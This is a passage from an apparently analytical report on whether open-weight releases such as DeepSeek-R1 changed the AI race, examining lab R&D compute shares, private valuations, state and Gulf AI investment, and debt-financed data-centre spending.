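| First half of 2026 | 70% | 4.9 | 4.1 | 45% |
| First half of 2026 | 80% | 3.3 | 5.7 | 64% |

In every case, Anthropic's R&D share fell while its spending on R&D compute rose. The fall could be small or very large, depending on a margin that nobody can infer from the total.

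The filing also shows that Anthropic has reasons both to raise and to lower the share of its compute that goes to research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, and that it wants to keep improving this ratio. Cutting research would be the quickest way to do so. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that it will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic is racing by its own account, however it divides its compute spending.

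### From capital spending to capability research

How much capital spending supports capability research depends on how much of the new capacity goes to frontier labs. Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to these labs. It estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and xAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million, and the labs also use chips from Google and Amazon.

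Suppose that labs get 40% of what the four largest spenders buy. The midpoint of those companies' guidance for 2026 is $730 billion. With research shares of 50% and 25%, the capital spending that supports capability research is:

$730 billion × 40% × 50% = $146 billion

$730 billion × 40% × 25% = $73 billion

The same calculation for 2025, with $410 billion of spending and a 50% research share, gives $82 billion. If the research share had halved in 2026, research investment would have fallen by 11% while total capital spending rose by 78%. If the share had stayed the same, research investment would also have risen by 78%. The 40% is only an assumption, and these sums are not annual research budgets, because the equipment lasts for years and companies can switch it to other work. But the calculation shows that research investment can either rise or fall when total capital spending reaches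 a record.

### Whether open releases caused the shift

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, a month before DeepSeek published R1. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, so at least one other Chinese company had reached similar methods separately.

R1 probably mattered more to developers that were behind. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, whereas DeepSeek described one that worked and cost little. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, announced a project to reproduce the method, Open-R1, the same month. Denain and Wu explain that if most R&D compute goes into finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip many of the experiments and copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

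If followers skip experiments, final training runs should take up more of their R&D compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's figure. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, though Denain and Wu consider that a lower bound. They regard the evidence from three companies as inconclusive. Followers can also learn from closed models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, so MiniMax might have needed fewer experiments even if nobody had published their training methods.

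Open models may still have affected how the leading labs use their compute. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. It argues that a company therefore can't rely on a fixed level of capability for long and has to keep developing better models or compete on other services. This pressure should raise the share of compute that goes to research. Open models could also raise that share by taking a lab's customers, which would leave it with less inference to run. Telling the two effects apart would require knowing how much compute the lab uses for research, as well as the share.

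## Private funding and valuations of frontier labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies in January 2025, so the prices investors paid in funding rounds are the closest thing to a market estimate of the labs' future profits. If open models had destroyed those profits, investors should have paid less for closed labs after R1.

Labs usually announce a post-money valuation, which includes the cash they have just raised. Subtracting that cash gives the pre-money valuation, or what investors think the existing company is worth. Labs also tend to quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

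### Prices before and after R1

Anthropic was raising money when R1 came out. On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before the release, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Funding at $60 Billion Value* (2025) reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion at a $60 billion valuation, including the new money. Anthropic closed the round on 3 March with $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion. The pre-money valuation was $58 billion both times, so investors bought more shares than had been discussed before R1, at the same price.

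Gan's race model suggests how far a lab's price should have fallen if R1 had calmed the race. In the three-lab example, each lab expects as much from ordinary income as from its one-in-three chance at the prize. If each source is worth 1, the lab is worth 2. A fourth equal lab cuts the chance to one in four, and the prize must also shrink by about 37% to stop the others racing harder. The chance is then worth about 0.47 and the lab about 1.47, a drop of about 26%. Anthropic's price would have been about $43 billion instead of $58 billion.

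Revenue growth could have hidden such a fall. VentureBeat cites a report that Anthropic's revenue grew 30% in the first two months of 2025, so investors who paid an unchanged price were paying about 23% less per dollar of revenue. But the price also held while revenue grew a year later, without R1. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described talks on 7 January 2026 at $350 billion before new money. Five weeks later, the company closed the round at that price, though it had raised $30 billion instead of $10 billion and its revenue run rate had grown by more than half since the end of 2025. Investors seem to settle the price early and then negotiate the amount. The steady price in 2025 is good evidence that R1 did not frighten Anthropic's investors into reopening the deal, but weaker evidence that they thought R1 was harmless.

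OpenAI's valuation also held. On 30 January 2025, Business Recorder's *SoftBank in talks to lead OpenAI funding round at $300 billion valuation* reported that SoftBank valued the company at $260 billion before new money, up from $150 billion a few months earlier. It also mentioned investors' concern that cheaper rivals would erode the revenue of labs like OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, again $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank was not a neutral judge, because it was a partner in Stargate, and $18 billion of the new money was meant for that venture, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round*.

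### Rounds from 2024 to 2026

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Most of the later figures come from the labs' own announcements: Anthropic (2025) for September 2025, Anthropic (2026) for February 2026, Anthropic (2026) for May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) for March 2026. OpenAI (2026) also gives the company's revenue at the end of 2024. For xAI, the September 2025 valuation comes from an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025), and the January 2026 valuation and revenue come from Sacra.

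| Lab and date | Raised | Post-money valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | about 4 (end of 2024) | 39 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 40 | 300 | 12.7 (forecast for 2025) | 24 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 24 | 36 |
| Anthropic, January 2025 (talks) | 2 | 60 | 0.875 | 69 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | about 1.3 | 47 |
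| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | 183 | over 5 | under 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | over 47 | under 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (stock market listing) | 81 | about 1,500 | over 65 (July) | under 23 |
| xAI, December 2024 | 6 | over 40 | n/a | n/a |
| xAI, September 2025 | over 10 | 200 | n/a | n/a |
| xAI, January 2026 | 20 | 230 | about 0.5 | 460 |

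OpenAI's ratio for March 2025 uses a forecast for the whole year, so it looks low next to the others. xAI's ratio is too high because it leaves out advertising revenue from the social network X, which xAI owned by then. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with shares, valuing it at $250 billion, but Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of xAI's market value.

Labs choose how to calculate run-rate revenue, but Anthropic's prospectus roughly confirms its figure for May 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $11.5 billion, or $46 billion annualized. The July figure comes from press reports collected in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*.

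The November valuation is an estimate. *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. If $1.4 trillion corresponds to $78, the final price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

### Growth in sales and in expectations

A valuation is revenue multiplied by the ratio in the last column, so its growth can be split into growth in sales and growth in what investors pay for each dollar of sales:

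- Anthropic, January 2025 to May 2026: 54 (revenue) × 0.30 (ratio) ≈ 16 (valuation)
- OpenAI, October 2024 to March 2026: 6 (revenue) × 0.90 (ratio) ≈ 5.4 (valuation)

On this measure, revenue accounts for all of the growth in valuations. Investors paid less per dollar of revenue at the end of the period than at the beginning, and much less in Anthropic's case.

A young company's ratio normally falls as it grows, because the early price already includes some of the expected growth, so the fall does not show that investors had become more pessimistic. If investors in January 2025 had correctly foreseen Anthropic's revenue and wanted a return of 30% a year, its value would have risen by only about 44% in the following 17 months. It rose 16-fold, or almost 15-fold after subtracting the money Anthropic raised in that time. Investors must have raised their estimate of its long-run profits roughly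 tenfold, because customers bought far more than investors had expected.

Growth on that scale would hide even a large effect of open models. Suppose R1 had permanently cut Anthropic's value by the 26% calculated above. Without R1, the company would have been worth about $1.3 trillion in May 2026 instead of $965 billion, and the difference could not be detected from the table.

### Labs with little revenue

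Some new labs had almost no sales, so their valuations reflect investors' expectations more directly. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024. In April 2025, about three months after R1 and still without a product, it reportedly raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation that summer, before releasing anything.

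R1 may even have helped new labs, because DeepSeek's published recipe made them look more likely to succeed, though it also meant that each would face more competitors. Investors who funded new labs because of the recipe would have added to the number of racers.

### Labs that release open models

Investors also funded companies that planned to release open models. The French lab Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, about twice its mid-2024 valuation. A month later, the American startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, up from about $545 million in March, to build open frontier models as a Western answer to DeepSeek.

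The Chinese open developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By early July, they had lost more than HK$400 billion (about $51 billion) in combined market value, and the release of Moonshot's K3 then sent both shares down again. Within days of that release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion, according to Taboga.

These valuations suggest that a model anyone can download can still be valuable to its developer. However, they are small compared with those of the leading closed labs. Moonshot's $30 billion valuation was about 3% of Anthropic's two months earlier, although K3 was close to the frontier. A shortage of chips and Western customers' reluctance to rely on a Chinese supplier probably explain part of that gap.

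Taboga argues that open weights shift profits within the industry instead of eliminating them. Customers usually buy a whole service, so a company can stay profitable if it has distribution, enough computing capacity, contracts that customers trust, and products that are hard to replace. Labs that sell little besides model access are more exposed. The high valuations of closed labs fit this argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic have hundreds of millions of users or large business contracts.

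### What investors may have expected

Investors may have expected a few labs to win most of the market, but probably not just one. Just before R1, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together worth about $257 billion. By May 2026 the total was about $2.1 trillion. If investors thought exactly one of the three would survive, they must have expected the winner to be worth $2.1 trillion on average. That is conceivable, since CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that Anthropic alone briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading. But in a contest with one winner, Anthropic's success should have hurt OpenAI, whose valuation instead nearly tripled in the year when Anthropic was catching up with it.

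Alternatively, investors may expect a market large enough for many labs. This would more easily explain why established labs, newcomers without products and open developers all became more valuable in the same period. Altimeter, Coatue, D1, Dragoneer and Sequoia invested in both OpenAI's March 2026 round and Anthropic's in May. They may have expected both labs to prosper, or they may have been hedging because they couldn't tell which would win.

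Momentum is a third possible explanation for the rise in valuations. In August 2026, *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that six of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion. It listed three months later at about $1.5 trillion, after a general fall in AI shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at just over $97. That drop took roughly $260 billion off Anthropic's value, about as much as all three labs had been worth before R1. Prices this unstable cannot be precise estimates of future profit. Still, Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue fell for most of the period, so enthusiasm alone does not explain the rise in its valuation, though it may explain more of xAI's.

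Private prices have other weaknesses as evidence. Investors negotiate for months, so the announcement date is weak evidence of when they decided. Headline valuations also leave out the conditions attached to the money. SoftBank's 2025 investment depended on OpenAI changing its legal structure, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone.

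Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing to OpenAI, provided about two thirds of that round. A supplier may accept a high share price because some of its money will come back as orders. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which removes some of these problems, but Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC were among the investors that had agreed to buy shares before the listing.

Failed funding rounds rarely become public, so the table would omit a closed lab that could not raise money after R1, or that gave up when investors offered half its previous valuation. The three labs in the table are also the ones that did best, so their valuations overstate how well closed labs in general did after cheap open models arrived.

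### How much was at stake

The valuations contradict the strong version of the calming hypothesis, in which open models left closed labs with little to gain. Investors did not lower Anthropic's valuation during the weeks when chip shares were collapsing, and by 2026 they valued both leading labs many times higher, even though K3 was freely available when Anthropic listed. But the labs' profits could be enormous and still be smaller than they would have been without open models.

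Higher valuations don't necessarily mean stronger racing either. In Gan's model, the pressure to race depends on the prize's share of the labs' total gains, not on its size in dollars. If the prize and the labs' ordinary income both grow eightfold, that share stays the same and the labs race no harder. If the market has room for many labs, most of the new value may be ordinary income, which would lower the share. Investors who value Anthropic at $965 billion could be betting on a decisive lead or on decades of steady sales.

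The funding has a more direct effect, because it lets labs buy computing that their revenue could not yet pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned competition when they announced their 2026 rounds. OpenAI wrote that the funding gave it the resources "to continue to lead", and Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said it would help the company "stay at the research frontier". Rao also cited "historic demand" from customers. If R1 had frightened investors away, both labs would have had to slow down, whether or not they wanted to.

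## Government and Gulf investment in AI compute

Governments and state-owned funds have also announced large investments in AI computing since R1. If a little-known Chinese company could nearly match OpenAI on a small budget, a country without a leading lab might think it could catch up too. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) treats the "DeepSeek Moment" as a turning point in AI's history and calls sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself, a defining phenomenon of the current period.

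The paper offers a theoretical framework and doesn't test whether R1 changed any government's plans. To show that R1 widened the race, one would need to find a state that took a step because of R1 that it had not already planned, and that became or funded a serious rival at the frontier.

### What states had planned before R1

| | Under way before R1 | Announced after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | MGX, a state fund aiming for $100 billion in assets (March 2024) | A 5 GW campus, including the $30 billion Stargate UAE (May 2025) |
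| Saudi Arabia | A plan for up to $100 billion of AI investment (reported November 2024) | Humain, a state-owned AI company (May 2025) |
| France | Preparations for an AI summit in Paris | €109 billion of investment (February 2025) |
| European Union | First seven "AI factories", based on public supercomputers (December 2024) | InvestAI, €200 billion (February 2025) |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, $1.25 billion (March 2024) | Call for proposals to build Indian models (January 2025) |

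Both Gulf states had decided to invest heavily before R1. Abu Dhabi's government set up MGX through its investment company Mubadala and the AI firm G42. In September 2024 MGX joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a fund for data centers and their power supply, and it was a founding investor in the American Stargate venture. MGX raised nearly $50 billion for another AI fund in June 2026, but by then, 17 months after R1, there were many other reasons to invest in AI.

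In November 2024, Nair, Martin and Ludlow reported that Saudi Arabia was planning "Project Transcendence", which would invest in data centers and startups to build a technology hub to rival the UAE's. The two neighbors were therefore competing to attract the AI industry before DeepSeek-R1 was released.

### India

The clearest case of an official citing DeepSeek is from India. On 28 January 2025, the day after chip shares sold off, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw responded to people who questioned the size of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. He pointed to what DeepSeek had achieved with its spending, "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model", according to NDTV's *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison*.

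Two days later his ministry asked for proposals to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses. It received 67. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* also reports that several Indian AI leaders said DeepSeek had inspired them. R1 may well have affected the timing of the call for proposals and the number of applicants, although Indian-made models had been part of the mission since 2024.

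At about the same time, the ministry announced that 18,693 AI chips would be available to Indian developers, up from the 10,000 it had originally planned. Suppliers could hardly have arranged that in the ten days after R1. But Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race* reported that Vaishnaw argued the number was large by comparing it with the roughly 2,000 chips he said DeepSeek had used to train its model. By the end of May 2025, India had more than 34,000 chips, according to Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

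His comparison made catching up look easier than it was. The $5.5 million covered only the training of DeepSeek-V3. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had spent $1.6 billion on servers, which is more than the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission. India's 34,000 chips equal less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025.

Vaishnaw used R1 to defend a small budget. If other latecomers reasoned as he did, open models could bring more countries into AI development while adding very little to global capital spending.

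### France and the European Union

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in AI investment for France on 9 February 2025, the evening before the Paris summit. He called it the "equivalent for France of what the United States announced with 'Stargate'", according to China Daily's *France to receive 109 billion euros in AI investment in coming years* (2025). At the summit he said the EU was "back in the race" (The Irish Times, 2025).

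Stargate and R1 came out a day apart, so the date of the French announcement can't separate their effects. But Stargate suggested that Europe would have to spend enormous sums to compete, while R1 suggested that it might not. Kritik Bakis' *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* describes alarm at Stargate, then hope after DeepSeek that the biggest spender would not necessarily win. The French total of €109 billion looks more like a response to Stargate. R1 may have helped by making European leaders believe that a response could succeed, and Semafor (2025) wrote that France wanted to "seize the DeepSeek moment".

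The €109 billion, too, is private rather than government money, which Table.Media's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes as investment over the coming years. Between €30 billion and €50 billion of it was to come from the UAE, for a campus of up to 1 GW. MGX, which had invested in Stargate, was therefore also helping to pay for France's response to it. Adding up national AI programs risks counting the same Emirati money for both countries.

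The EU announced InvestAI at the same summit. Impakter put its size at €200 billion and wrote that DeepSeek had given hope to countries that feared being left behind. Most of the money was to come from private investors. About €20 billion was for "gigafactories", computing centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies and researchers could train very large models. The gigafactories are closer to racing than anything in the French total, because they are meant to produce European models that can compete with the best. But each would have half as many chips as the cluster xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025.

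### The Gulf states and American chips

The Gulf announcements came in one week in May 2025, almost four months after R1. Saudi Arabia's crown prince launched Humain on 12 May, the day before Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh with the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). On 15 May, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

American export rules explain this timing better than R1 does. A week before R1's release, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped most countries' purchases of advanced chips, including those of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India but not France. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would scrap the rule. According to The New Arab, earlier restrictions on the UAE reflected its close ties to China. G42 could not have filled a 5 GW campus with Nvidia chips while those limits applied.

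In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). R1 could have contributed indirectly by making American officials keener to have the Gulf build on American technology before China offered an alternative. But those officials had already worried about the UAE's ties to China for years.

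Export rules determined when the Gulf states could buy chips, but they wanted the chips partly because their economies rely on oil. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that both governments want sources of growth other than oil and gas, and that they advertise their land and abundant energy to AI developers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026)). A country with that plan would want data centers whether the best models were open or closed.

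### What the Gulf had built by late 2026

G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the UAE–US AI Campus, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In December 2025, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for this capacity were complete. They were only then entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

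The 200 MW is 4% of the planned campus and about a quarter of the capacity Epoch AI estimates was running at Abilene in November. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the later phases across several sites and may put some underground. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Electricity supply could also constrain the project. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

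Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, is further behind. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. By September 2026 Humain was talking about more than 6 GW. That month MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that construction had begun on the first 100 MW of a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. In October another 100 MW site, in Riyadh, was still out to tender, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

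Humain's announced deals show who is likely to use the computing capacity. Fortune (2025) reported its agreement with xAI, and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported its agreement with Nebius, a Dutch cloud company. The last two rows come from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) and EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

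| User | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | Agreement announced November 2025 |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement; site opens in phases from late 2027 |
| Unnamed American customer | 50 MW | Planned for June 2027, subject to final agreements |
| Humain's own cloud service | 20 MW | Planned for summer 2027, subject to final agreements |

### How open weights could help a latecomer

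The simplest way an open model can help a country build its own is by serving as the base. Pretraining is expensive, and a country that downloads a strong pretrained model has to pay only for the later stages of training. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5. The UAE had agreed four months earlier to cut its AI ties with China, but using a published model requires no continuing relationship with its developer.

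Other states have used open models in similar ways. India planned to host DeepSeek's models on its own servers and check their safety and security, according to Lingua Sinica. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that Humain is working with Nvidia's open Nemotron models.

A downloaded model also eases the fear of depending on foreign developers, because they can't switch it off. This could either increase or reduce racing. A government that mainly wants independence may be satisfied with an adapted open model and feel less need to pay for a frontier model of its own. Baciak and colleagues' framework gives a reason to expect this. It scores AI systems on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, and lets each country weight the four differently. A country that cares most about affordability and compliance may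 prefer several small, specialized models to one at the frontier.

Open weights could also shift the advantage to countries with the chips and electricity to run AI models, once every country can get a good one. That would favor Gulf states, which have plenty of energy and money but few leading AI researchers. R1's release could therefore have strengthened the case for building data centers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

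The largest named users of the Gulf states' new AI capacity are OpenAI and xAI, whose leading models are closed. If open models were the main reason to build, the Gulf states would probably reserve much of that capacity for running them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* mentions neither DeepSeek nor open models. It presents the project as a way to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". This arrangement leaves the UAE dependent on American companies for both the model and the chips.

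### Landlords and developers

A state that only rents out data centers is not racing, because it earns rent whichever lab wins. The agreement for the Abu Dhabi campus reserves the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A G42 executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* said the company was also discussing the campus's other four gigawatts with American hyperscalers. Humain's goal of supplying 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034 is likewise a goal for renting out computing.

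There is a stronger case that India and the EU are seeking their own models, and the UAE does both. The UAE was publishing Falcon models in 2023, before Llama 3.1 or R1, so neither release caused its ambition to develop AI. None of these efforts has yet produced a lab that OpenAI or Anthropic would fear losing to. The UAE's K2 Think has about one twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. A state whose models trail this far behind has little chance of winning the prize in Gan's model, so it puts little pressure on the leaders.

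Gulf money may affect the race more by helping the labs that are already ahead. The UAE is paying for computing in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI can use and has promised to invest in Stargate's American sites. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). This money could let a closed American lab train its next model sooner.

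## Debt, bubbles and other explanations of the spending

Gulf funds supply only a small part of the money behind AI data centers. Most comes from the large technology companies' own businesses, and a growing part comes from bond investors, banks and chip suppliers. If these backers have supplied money too freely, spending could have risen without any developer hurrying to beat a rival. The table lists this and other possible causes, with a sign that would point to each.

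| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| More paying customers | Data centers are full, rental prices hold up, and orders slow soon after sales do |
| Easy credit | Spending follows interest rates and lenders' terms |
| Suppliers funding their customers | Orders fall when suppliers stop lending or investing |
| A bubble | Spending falls with share prices, even if customers use as much AI as before |
| Tax breaks | Companies shift purchases toward the dates and equipment that qualify |
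| Dearer equipment | Dollars spent grow faster than computing power |

None of these signs would rule out racing, because several causes can operate at once.

### How companies pay for data centers

At first, the largest companies paid for most of their data centers with cash from their operations, whereas the companies that laid fiber-optic cable in the 1990s had mostly borrowed.

This difference is shrinking. 智通财经's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* (2026) reports an S&P Global Market Intelligence study of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. After the October 2026 results, analysts forecast that the five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. They had raised their forecasts for those years by $189 billion for capital spending but only $102 billion for cash flow. They now expect the companies' combined net debt to reach $285 billion in fiscal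 2028, twice what they expected in August. That is still small compared with the $5.8 trillion the five are likely to spend from 2026 to 2030.

Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, has turned negative at two of the companies. Meta's fell below zero in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to iNews24's *천문학적 AI 투자* (2026), although its cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow for the same five companies plus SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, and a recovery only in 2029.

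Bonds fill much of the gap. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $368 billion of investment-grade bonds (those rated relatively safe) in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027, according to 环球网. For 2027, it also expects $65 billion of riskier borrowing and $25–35 billion of asset-backed securities. The 2027 total of about $545 billion equals 39% of JPMorgan's forecast for that year's capital spending, though much of the money will pay for projects in 2028.

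A company can also keep a data center mostly off its own books by using a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up only to own and finance one asset. Meta did this in October 2025 for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the vehicle and Meta owns 20%. The vehicle pays about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment, largely with bond investors' money. Meta rents the site on leases with an initial term of four years, which it can extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the owners for a fall in the site's value, up to a cap. Meta therefore keeps some of the risk of owning Hyperion, but most of the construction cost stays out of its capex.

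Ordinary leases have a similar effect. At the end of September 2026, Meta had signed $355.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than twice its capex for the year. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings has warned that public information may understate hyperscalers' exposure to AI debt (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

Low interest rates are a poor explanation for the boom, because companies increased their spending even as borrowing became more expensive. Long-term yields averaged about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024. On 4 December 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Lenders may still have been unusually willing to finance AI at those rates.

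### A circular deal

Critics call a deal circular when a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, is a large example. The lease and loan amounts below come from KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, and the interest terms from Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

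1. Anthropic commits $125.2 billion to lease computing power for five years, or about $6.3 billion a quarter on average.
2. Broadcom agrees to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. Suppose that in one quarter Anthropic pays $4.3 billion in cash and $2 billion in notes.
3. The notes carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, the $2 billion would grow to $3.1 billion.
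4. Anthropic repays the debt, or the holder converts it into Anthropic shares.

Broadcom provides no cash under the notes, but it lets Anthropic use chips now and pay later. Anthropic has since put the Broadcom lease at $161.2 billion in its filing, so the notes could cover between a quarter and a third of the rent.

Outside lenders finance chip purchases. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (October 2026) announced a special-purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to support the equipment's value up to the amount of the senior loans, which the vehicle must repay first. If Anthropic stopped paying and the used chips sold for too little, Broadcom would bear part of the loss.

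Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Deals like this let a lab get computing power before its revenue can pay for it, but the supplier's money covers only part of the bill, in this case at most a quarter.

The deals also suggest a race among chip suppliers. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its own finances to support sales and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Chip suppliers could compete this way even if the labs felt no need to hurry.

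### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to pay

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI does not seem to have contracted for all of it. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein estimates that its disclosed deals would cost $614 billion by 2030 if every project went to plan, and less if some ran late or fell through (杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it generates from 2026 to 2030, and will have to raise the difference from investors or lenders.

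Anthropic's stock market filings give more detail. The main total in the table comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the conditional part from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), and the payments outside the total from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

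| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Total, mostly for computing, through 2045 | 900.9 |
| Falling before the end of 2030 | 451.6 |
| Due in the year from 30 September 2026 | 70.7 |
| Conditional or open to termination (out of an earlier total of 895.4) | 213.8 |
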